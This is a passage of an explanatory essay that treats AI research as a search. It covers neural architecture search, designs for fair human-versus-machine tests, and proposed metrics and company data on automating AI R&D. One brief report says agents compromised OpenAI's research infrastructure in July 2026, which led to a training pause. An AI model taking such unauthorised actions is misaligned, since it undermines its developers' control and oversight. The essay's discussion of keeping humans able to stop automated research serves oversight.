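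Tan and Le then enlarged B0 with a scaling rule. Researchers usually enlarged a network by adding layers, widening them or using higher-resolution images. Tan and Le argued that all three should grow together, because a higher-resolution image needs more layers to take in the whole picture and more channels to record the detail. Each step of their rule multiplies depth by 1.2, width by 1.1 and image resolution by 1.15. The number of operations is proportional to depth and to the squares of width and resolution, so each step multiplies it by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or about 1.9. Tan and Le chose the form of the rule themselves and used a small grid search to find the three constants.

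The search produced EfficientNet-B0, which reached 77.1% on ImageNet. ResNet-50 reached 76.0% with about ten times as many operations. Enlarging B0 with a hand-written scaling rule added 7.2 points, bringing the largest version, B7, to 84.3%, but B7 needs much more computing. The rule also improved MobileNets and ResNets, two hand-designed families, so it didn't depend on the search. Calling EfficientNet a "searched architecture" gives the search program credit for the scaling rule as well.

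The table compares it with ConvNeXt, which Liu and colleagues built by hand from borrowed parts, with ASI-Arch, and with how OpenAI's researchers work today. The last column is based on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers AI research in general, not just architecture.

| Question | EfficientNet (2019) | ConvNeXt (2022) | ASI-Arch (2025) | OpenAI's researchers (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
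| Who sets the goal and space? | People, reusing an earlier space | People, using choices from vision Transformers | People chose the baseline, scoring formula and papers, but no fixed list of parts | People set the priorities |
| Who proposes? | A program for B0, people for the scaling rule | People | A language model | People and agents, in unknown proportions |
| Who runs the trials? | A program for B0, people for the scaling tests | People | Agents, which also fix failed code | Increasingly agents, with people stepping in |
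| Who judges? | A fixed formula for B0, people for the rest | People, weighing accuracy against computing | A formula that includes a language model's rating, with people choosing the finalists | People, with agents helping to analyse results |
| Who decides on adoption? | People | People | People | People |

People set the goal and decide on adoption in all four columns, which differ only in the three rows between. It is reasonable to ask whether any one of these jobs is human or automated, but the question has no single answer for EfficientNet, ASI-Arch or OpenAI as a whole.

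Some cells hide a lot of variation. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is a minimal share of what its agents write, but a short plan can still decide what everybody does next. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

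### Did neural architecture search lose?

People designed nearly all the architectures in today's large language models. Concluding from this that NAS lost to hand design usually means comparing a few search projects with the best results of a whole field over many years.

Suppose 1,000 hand-design projects and 10 search projects each have a 1% chance of producing an architecture that lasts. On average, the hand-design projects would produce ten lasting architectures, while the search projects would have about a 90% chance of producing none (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Anyone looking only at the winners would conclude that automated search had failed, even though each project had the same chance of success.

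A fairer comparison is between a typical search and a typical hand-design project. By that standard hand design looks much less impressive, because most published modifications fail to beat the baseline when retested. Searches have also won some direct contests. An automatically tuned network beat human experts in a 2015 machine learning competition. In 2019 Clune pointed out that an architecture found by search held the record on ImageNet, a benchmark that "armies of human scientists" had already worked on. White and colleagues wrote in 2023 that NAS had outperformed the best human designs on many tasks.

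However, NAS was also a large field. White and colleagues count over 1,000 NAS papers between 2020 and early 2023. If each paper had been a serious attempt to replace the Transformer, with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that none would succeed would have been about 1 in 23,000. Many of the papers instead proposed faster search methods or searched small spaces of image classifiers. But that means NAS researchers chose problems that did not lead to better language models, which counts against NAS as they practised it.

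The verdict is therefore fair as a judgment of the NAS research programme for language models up to about 2024. It doesn't show that a program is worse than a person at finding architectures given the same starting point and resources, because nobody had run that comparison.

### A fair test

A fair test would give human and machine teams the same starting design, code, compute and collection of papers. Both would search the same space and score their designs on the same tasks. Neither would see the final tests, which an outside group would run with new random seeds and larger models.

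The experiment by Liu, An and colleagues is a good template, although it compared machines only with other machines. Every candidate got the same amount of compute, so a design that needed more operations per token trained on less text. A design that took more than 1.2 times as long to train as the baseline was disqualified. Rejected and failed proposals counted towards the 80 rounds, so a team couldn't hide its failures.

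Their results also show why the final tests should be separate. The winning design raised the retrieval score from 28.9% to 50.0% during the search, but only from 25.8% to 29.8% in the full evaluation, where the model had to write out the answer itself. With 1.3 billion weights, the score rose only from 66.9% to 67.3%, although the design still beat the baseline in every category.

One team on each side wouldn't be enough, because the machine team would win half the time even if there were no real difference. With three teams on each side, the machine teams would take the top three places by luck only once in 20 tests, and with four on each side, they would take the top four only once in 70.

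Labour is harder to equalize than computing, because a person can think for a month without using a processor, while an agent's thinking costs money by the minute. One version of the test could give both sides the same number of trials and ignore the cost of thinking, which would show who makes better proposals. Another could give both sides the same total budget, including salaries and the agents' running costs. A machine team could easily lose the first version and win the second.

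The worst problem is that the teams may already have read about the answer. Suppose an agent starts from the recurrent translation models of 2016 and has to find something as good as the Transformer. Any current language model was trained on many descriptions of the Transformer, so even if the collection left out the 2017 paper, the model would probably propose attention straight away, and the test would measure its memory. A person hired today would have the same advantage, but the Transformer's inventors did not, so comparing a current model with the historical record is unfair to them.

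This may already affect published results. Xu and colleagues first reported the ASI-Arch search in July 2025 and released the 105 winning designs. They later repeated parts of the search with a newer model, whose training text may have included those designs. The comparison with OpenEvolve is more reliable because both systems used the newer model and could benefit from anything it had memorized.

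One solution is to train a language model only on text from before a certain date. That is expensive, and misdated later documents can easily end up in the training data. It is simpler to start both sides today on a problem that nobody has solved, so that there are no later papers for the model to remember. The model would still know more of the older literature than any person could read. That advantage should count if a company is choosing between a person and a model for a job, but it is unfair if the test is meant to compare how people and machines reason.

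### A cheaper process or a new one

Even if human and automated design have a great deal in common, people can disagree about what follows for the automation of AI research.

On one reading, automation makes an old process cheaper. Researchers have always proposed variants, tested them and kept a few, and agents now do more of this work. If so, we should expect familiar results, including winners whose scores overstate how good they are and a preference for designs that suit current chips. We should also expect the best result to improve much more slowly than the number of trials grows, unless each search builds on real early gains.

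Most current evidence fits this reading. At OpenAI, agents now do much of the work of running experiments, but people still choose the priorities. In ASI-Evolve, Xu and colleagues extended the same kind of loop from architectures to preparing training data and designing training algorithms, again with people setting the goals. Somebody would still have to pick the measure to improve even if agents could improve any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, as Karpathy expects (Fortune, 2026).

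The other reading is that automation becomes a new process once machines also set the goals and judge the results. One reason to want this, from Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms, is that a fixed goal can mislead a search when the goal is far away. Nobody could breed intelligent animals from bacteria by selecting for IQ scores, because all the bacteria would score zero. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led to the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. Clune therefore wants algorithms that invent their own tasks and the reward that defines success at each one.

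A research community already gets some of this benefit because its members have different goals. This makes their results hard to compare, but it also means that somebody may be working on radar. A program with one fixed score lacks this protection.

ASI-Arch is a small step towards machine judgement. A language model rates each design on qualities such as elegance and novelty, and this rating makes up a third of the score. The formula caps the credit for better loss and accuracy, so the rating counts for relatively more as the search goes on. People still set the scale by rating DeltaNet at 5 and a later human design at 10.

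The choice between the readings matters for safety because people can still stop a search when they set its goal or decide whether to adopt its results. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. A company could pause training even if agents ran every experiment, but not if agents also decided whether to continue. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

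Machine judges could also make the search itself worse. In Hull's account of science, rivals have an incentive to find mistakes in each other's work. If copies of one model propose, review and select the designs, they may all miss the same mistakes, and they lack a rival's incentive to look for them.

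## How to measure the automation of AI research if research is a search

### Automated trials before language models

Companies and governments have begun to ask what share of AI research is now automated. Measuring that share requires a baseline from a time when people did all the work, and in architecture research that time ended years ago. Researchers were using programs to launch and score trials long before language models could write working code.

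The project that Strubell and colleagues documented shows why automation is hard to measure. Its 4,789 training jobs came from 123 grid searches, or about 39 jobs per search. If each search took one human decision, about 97% of the jobs needed no decision of their own, which would make the project almost fully automated by 2018. But people chose the settings for every search, read the results and decided what to try next, so the automated share of proposing and judging variants was zero.

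Anyone reporting the automated share of research therefore has to specify a function, such as proposing variants or running trials, and a baseline date. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes two company frameworks with quite different baselines. OpenAI's safety framework has a threshold for models that help as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant would, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The test in Anthropic's framework is whether AI has compressed two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

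A third baseline comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. By Anthropic's timeline, its staff were using chatbots to write short pieces of code from 2023 and coding agents from 2025, so the factor of eight compares heavy AI assistance with a mixture of light assistance and none. The increase over 2021 alone is probably larger.

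The baseline for measuring automation also shifts as people get used to a tool. For example, few people now describe a script that launches a grid search as automated research. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may not report the time a tool saves them once they stop thinking of the task as part of their job.

### Fourteen proposed measures

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the policy research centre GovAI, proposed 14 metrics in March 2026. Five involve experiments on AI systems, two are staff surveys, three monitor daily research work, and four describe how a company organizes its people, money and computing. Four of the 14 relate most directly to the search for better designs.

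Compute efficiency is the yearly reduction in the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. If a certain benchmark score took 10²⁴ operations last year and takes half as many this year, efficiency has doubled. Of the four measures, this is the closest to the goal of an architecture search because it tracks accumulated improvements, but it doesn't show whether a person worked them out on paper or an agent found them after 10,000 trials. Better training data can also raise it.

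To measure how researchers spend their time, software would sort their screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. Chan and colleagues would regard a large shift from doing research to directing and checking AI as strong evidence of automation. But the time a task takes is a poor measure of its influence on a search, since choosing the search space may take an afternoon and determine a year of trials. The software would also miss the thinking researchers do away from their screens.

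Compute distribution is how a company divides its computing among activities such as final training, experiments, running agents for its own staff and serving customers. If computing for internal agents grows faster than computing for customers, the company is probably automating more of its work rather than just growing. But the share that goes to experiments is a poor measure of the number of trials, as the comparison between SmolLM3 and the Evolved Transformer search showed.

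Capital share is the simplest to calculate:

(computing costs for research and development ÷ all research and development spending) × 100

Suppose a company spends $600 million on computing for research and $400 million on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 60%. If agents that cost $100 million to run replace staff who cost $100 million, the share rises to 70%. But if the company keeps all its staff and doubles its computing budget to run bigger experiments, the share rises to 75%, even though people do the same jobs as before. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest reading the capital share together with the distribution of computing.

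None of the 14 metrics counts trials or measures the hit rate, which is the share of trials that researchers keep. The closest are the amount of computing used for experiments and the proportion of AI-generated work, such as code or analyses, that has defects. The defect rate is quite different from a hit rate because an agent can write flawless code for a useless variant. The omission is understandable, since Chan and colleagues designed many of the metrics to track whether people can still oversee the research.

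AI can improve a search without adding trials. Chan and colleagues mention an early experiment from 2025 in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. A company that used such a system to discard weak ideas might make more progress with fewer trials than before, but measures based on activity would show a decline.

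### Which parts of the search OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI has published more than most companies about how its researchers use agents. In September 2026, OpenAI sorted the text and code that its coding agents produced into six phases of research, following Epoch AI's classification. The phases loosely match the functions of a search.

| Phase | What it includes | Nearest function in a search |
|---|---|---|
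| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Select |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Propose |
| Build | Code and datasets | Prepare the trial |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models | Score |
| Analyse | Results of experiments, behaviour of models | Score and select |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | Build on earlier results |

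In January most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with noticeable increases in technical help and run monitoring. Several teams had held office hours for colleagues whose experiments wouldn't run, but attendance fell during the year and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output, and people still set the priorities, which suggests that automation has gone furthest in the middle phases of research.

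Success rates vary widely even within those phases. In its next report, in November, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the same months, so some of the increase may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

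That effect could be large. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the tasks are easy, the overall rate is 23%. If researchers learn to hand over mostly easy tasks, so that 72% are easy, the rate doubles to 46% even though the agents haven't improved. This is an extreme case, and OpenAI's agents surely did improve between March and October. To separate the two causes, OpenAI could have new agents attempt a fixed sample of tasks from March.

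The success rates also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Anthropic's index instead measures the share of the company's AI research and development work that Claude led, with tasks weighted by the time people would need. That share was an estimated 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 46% success rate and the 26% share could come from companies with very similar levels of automation. If researchers delegated half of their work and agents completed 46% of that half, agents would complete 23% of the total.

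Measures of activity have grown fastest. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at list prices, and by October it was $2,400. Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday in August and 5.7 in October. These figures measure the size of the search budget, much of which can go to variants that fail.

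The number of experiments seems to have grown much less. In September OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though it noted that its computing supply had grown too. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, read the charts in the November report as showing that experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off, while token use had grown roughly tenfold since July.

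Grendel1209 took this as evidence against a separate finding that AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, since the two companies' models are similar. But a flat number of experiments doesn't imply a flat rate of progress, because researchers who choose or design their experiments better can find more improvements with the same number. The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, lists experiments among its "outputs", next to lines of code and an index of model capabilities, but in a search an experiment is a trial, which costs money and may produce nothing.

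### More trials and less progress

To see how trials differ from progress, suppose a team runs 200 trials a month. It then lets its agents launch experiments, and a year later it runs 600 a month.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trials a month | 200 | 600 |
| Hit rate | 2% | 1% |
| Real improvements | 4 | 6 |
| Gain per improvement | 1% | 0.5% |
| Total gain | 4% | 3% |
| Cost at $1,000 a trial | $200,000 | $600,000 |
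| Cost per 1% gain | $50,000 | $200,000 |

The team runs three times as many trials and finds 50% more improvements, but its progress falls by a quarter, so each percentage point takes four times as many trials. To match its old pace with gains of 0.5% each, it would need eight improvements, a hit rate of 1.33%.

Luck can hide the decline. Suppose 1% of the useless variants also pass the test because of noise. The team would record about six hits a month in the first period, of which four are real, and about twelve in the second, of which six are real. It would then report twice as many hits in the period when it made less progress.

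However, tripling the number of trials can't by itself slow a team down. If the team had kept its original 200 trials and added 400 others, it would still have gained at least 4%. The extra trials must have displaced better ones. This could happen if agents filled the processors with tests of weak ideas, or if checking results left researchers less time to think of good experiments. The easy improvements may also have run out, in which case the hit rate would have fallen even without the agents.

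Evidence about the quality of agents' proposals is mixed. The people OpenAI interviewed for its November report criticized the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Interviews can't establish a hit rate, but these suggest that agents have begun to contribute to the proposals.

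Loose descriptions of success are easy to misread. In a discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR, one commenter reported testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones "about as often". This could mean as often per test, in which case the number of good ideas rose with the number of tests, or as often per month, in which case the extra tests produced no additional good ideas.

### When only one stage gets faster

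Even if the hit rate stays the same, the number of useful trials may grow much less than the speed of any one task. Suppose building experiments takes 40% of a team's research time and agents make it ten times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before, while building shrinks from 40% of the old time to 4%. The whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56

Instant coding would raise the overall speedup only to 1 / 0.6, or 1.67. This relationship is Amdahl's law. The work that agents didn't speed up now takes about 94% of the team's time, so making the agents faster still would help little until they could help with other work.

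The result can be worse if faster building creates more work elsewhere. If checking the agents' code adds time equal to 10% of the old total, the speed-up falls to 1 / (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.04), or 1.35. The result can also be better, because people may use the time saved to do work they previously had to skip.

This reasoning helps to interpret Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. One comment on Kwa's essay considers a case where coding originally took half of everyone's time and each piece of code still requires the same amount of other work. Faster coding could then at most double the amount of code. With the same amount of other work per piece of code, an eightfold increase would require coding to have taken at least seven eighths of the time. It is more likely that engineers are producing code that needs less planning, or that they wouldn't have bothered to write before, so eight times as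 much code is probably much less than eight times as much research.

People disagree about how much faster researchers must become to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed with its Mythos model, or about a 40-fold acceleration of labour. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research guessed that about fivefold would be enough, and understood the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to imply about eightfold.

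Under Amdahl's law, a small disagreement about labour's share of research time could produce those widely different estimates. Labour must account for 62.5% of the time if accelerating it fivefold doubles the rate of progress, and 51% if doubling takes a 40-fold acceleration. A company can't measure that share precisely enough to choose between the estimates, particularly because labour and computing can partly replace each other. Measuring progress directly is therefore safer than inferring it from a productivity survey.

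A survey's sample and questions can also limit what it shows. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of how staff used a model, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In another Anthropic survey, four of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. Even if those 18 were a random sample of the company's researchers, the share of all its researchers who held that view could be anywhere from about 9% to 45%.

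### AI-written code and a steady pace

Google DeepMind is the clearest reported case of high automation without faster progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capabilities kept rising at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

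A month later the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. In that article, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so it doesn't require agents to run the whole process.

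Both statements can be true. The October report measured the pace of progress, while Kavukcuoglu described one of its causes. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress without AI would have slowed, and a lab might need a great deal of AI help just to stay on its old trend. If research is a search, progress can hold steady while the hit rate falls and the number of trials rises. Kavukcuoglu may also have been more optimistic than the data justified. The lab could help settle this by publishing the number of trials behind each year's gains.

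Whether a trend counts as steady also depends on when the chart starts. Epoch AI found strong evidence that AI capabilities have accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures. Two straight lines fitted these three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast. A lab whose chart began after the change would report steady progress, while a lab whose chart began in 2023 would see an acceleration. Neither chart would show whether agents contributed to the acceleration, because it coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

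METR tried to separate these causes at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, it examined internal data and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. On clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to a summary by the website Globaia, the historical rate covers March 2024 to October 2025, and METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. AI alone would then have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the historical one.

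METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, so this is a much better measure of acceleration than lines of code or tokens. It also has a stated starting date. But no comparison group worked without AI, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vague goals. METR also found that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

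These findings don't contradict Google DeepMind's. The two companies use different models and indexes, and a company can double its rate of progress on well-defined tasks while its broader index rises steadily.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Kaplan is right, the search for better methods contributes more than the growth of the final training runs, which makes the search worth measuring. Computing still matters, because any search needs it for its trials, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

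### The budget at which people become the better buy

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that takes cost into account, called the expenditure horizon. It is the amount of money at which people and an agent would make the same progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

Suppose people can improve a program by 1% for every $2,500. An agent starts well and then slows down, as in this invented example.

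| Money spent | Agent's total gain | People's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 1.4% | 4.0% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000, but a sensible manager would switch to people well before that, because most of the agent's advantage comes early. The first $1,000 spent on the agent buys progress that would have cost $2,000 in labour. That $1,000 saving is gone if the manager lets the agent continue to $3,000.

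METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun. To estimate the cost of human progress, it interviewed two prolific contributors, who implied that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. A language model's estimates of the effort behind recent records gave a similar result, though METR considered them very speculative.

It then ran six long agent searches starting from record number 78, set in March 2026. Training took 85.56 seconds at that point, so a 1% gain saved less than a second. After more than $10,000 of spending per agent, the estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000.

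The zeros came from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. When METR repeated the training with each model's final program, it was no faster than the starting point. The apparent progress during the runs came from keeping variants that had scored well by luck. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements. Even for the best models, METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the contributions.

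Unlike counts of code and tokens, the method therefore includes retests of the winners, an assessment of whether other people could use them, and the cost of the agent's failures. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, because METR gave the agents constant access to a lot of hardware. If experiments account for 80% of a search's cost and agents' tokens for 20%, making the tokens free would cut the cost by only a fifth.

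The $2,500 human cost covers only labour, while the agents' costs include experiments. Adding the cost of the computing that human contestants use would raise the cost of human progress and lengthen the agents' horizons. METR thinks its estimates of human cost could be much too high or much too low, but expects the ranking of the models to be fairly stable.

METR also offers a reason why an agent that beats people at $1,000 can't double its gain by running twice. It compares research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches will pick those quickly, and sending it back to the same tree won't help. In terms of a search, the agent can propose only some kinds of improvement, and extra trials don't enlarge its search space. An equally capable agent will do worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on, so reports of a horizon should include a date and a record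 of earlier agent work.

The measure has other limits. The NanoGPT model is tiny. An agent could look better than it is if it was trained on the contest or read about later records. METR also compared agents working alone with people working alone, although most researchers now work with agents. A person who chooses the direction and leaves the tuning to an agent may do better than either alone, and METR would like to see this tested.

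The $3,000 figure is for models that companies have since replaced. Prime Intellect's later runs on another track of the contest suggest that newer agents can keep improving for longer, although the company didn't estimate what the same progress would have cost in human labour. If agents' gains eventually slow no faster than people's, the two curves will never cross and there will be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened throughout leading AI research, that research would count as automated by many definitions. The useful measure would then be the cost of each further 1% improvement.

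### What companies could report

If research is a search, a company could start measuring its automation by counting trials. It would have to define a trial, because a job that repeats a run with a new seed doesn't test a new idea. It should also record whether a person, a language model or a fixed sweep proposed each variant. Keeping sweeps separate solves much of the problem of setting a zero point for automation, because a grid search from 2018 wouldn't be counted as the work of an AI researcher.

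Measuring the hit rate requires a record of failures, which has always been the weakest part of the community's search. Automation may help here, because agents log everything they try in detail. The hit rate from before agents arrived will be harder to measure. Chan and colleagues expect leading companies to track their computing meticulously, so a company could sample jobs from 2024 and work out which of them tested new ideas and which of those ideas it kept. This would give a rough baseline for the current hit rate. An idea should count as a hit only if its gain exceeds the noise floor in fresh runs.

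Many gains that pass this test will fail to transfer to another codebase or a larger model. Retesting every kept change at full scale would cost too much, but retesting a random sample would be enough. In the invented example above, the team that ran 600 trials had six real improvements a month, worth 3% in total. If half of them failed in the final model, the lasting gain would be 1.5%, and each percentage point would cost $400,000 instead of $200,000. The company should measure the surviving changes together in one model, because their combined gain is usually smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

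Cost per lasting gain combines most of this into one number. It should include wages, agents' tokens, experiments and the time people spend reviewing results, including for failed trials. A company could then compare its figures from year to year even if the number of trials changed completely. The cost may rise because improvements are getting harder to find, rather than because agents are doing badly. To check, the company could give a few teams of people the same problem without agents. This is close to another of Chan and colleagues' metrics, a controlled comparison of people, AI systems and mixed teams.

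Two of the 14 metrics would help show who sets the goals and judges the results, which no number can describe. One is a survey that researchers would complete whenever they make a major decision, such as launching a large training run. They would report, for example, whether an AI system had proposed the options or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. The other is a list of the actions that agents may take without human approval. Chan and colleagues caution that such a list may not match practice, because approval can become a formality.

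Companies have reasons to keep some of this secret. Chan and colleagues consider the distribution of computing and the role of AI in major decisions highly sensitive, and suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments or combine them into industry-wide figures. Publishing a hit rate would probably give competitors less to copy than describing the successful methods. OpenAI has said that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Outsiders would still need to check the figures, since a company might understate its automation to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to attract investors.

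Separating these functions in a report would also make a sudden change easier to detect. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate nearly all of its research and still depend on people for one task, such as setting the overall direction. If that task took 2% of researchers' time, handing it to agents would add only two percentage points to a measure of hours automated, but it could remove the last limit on how fast the whole search runs.
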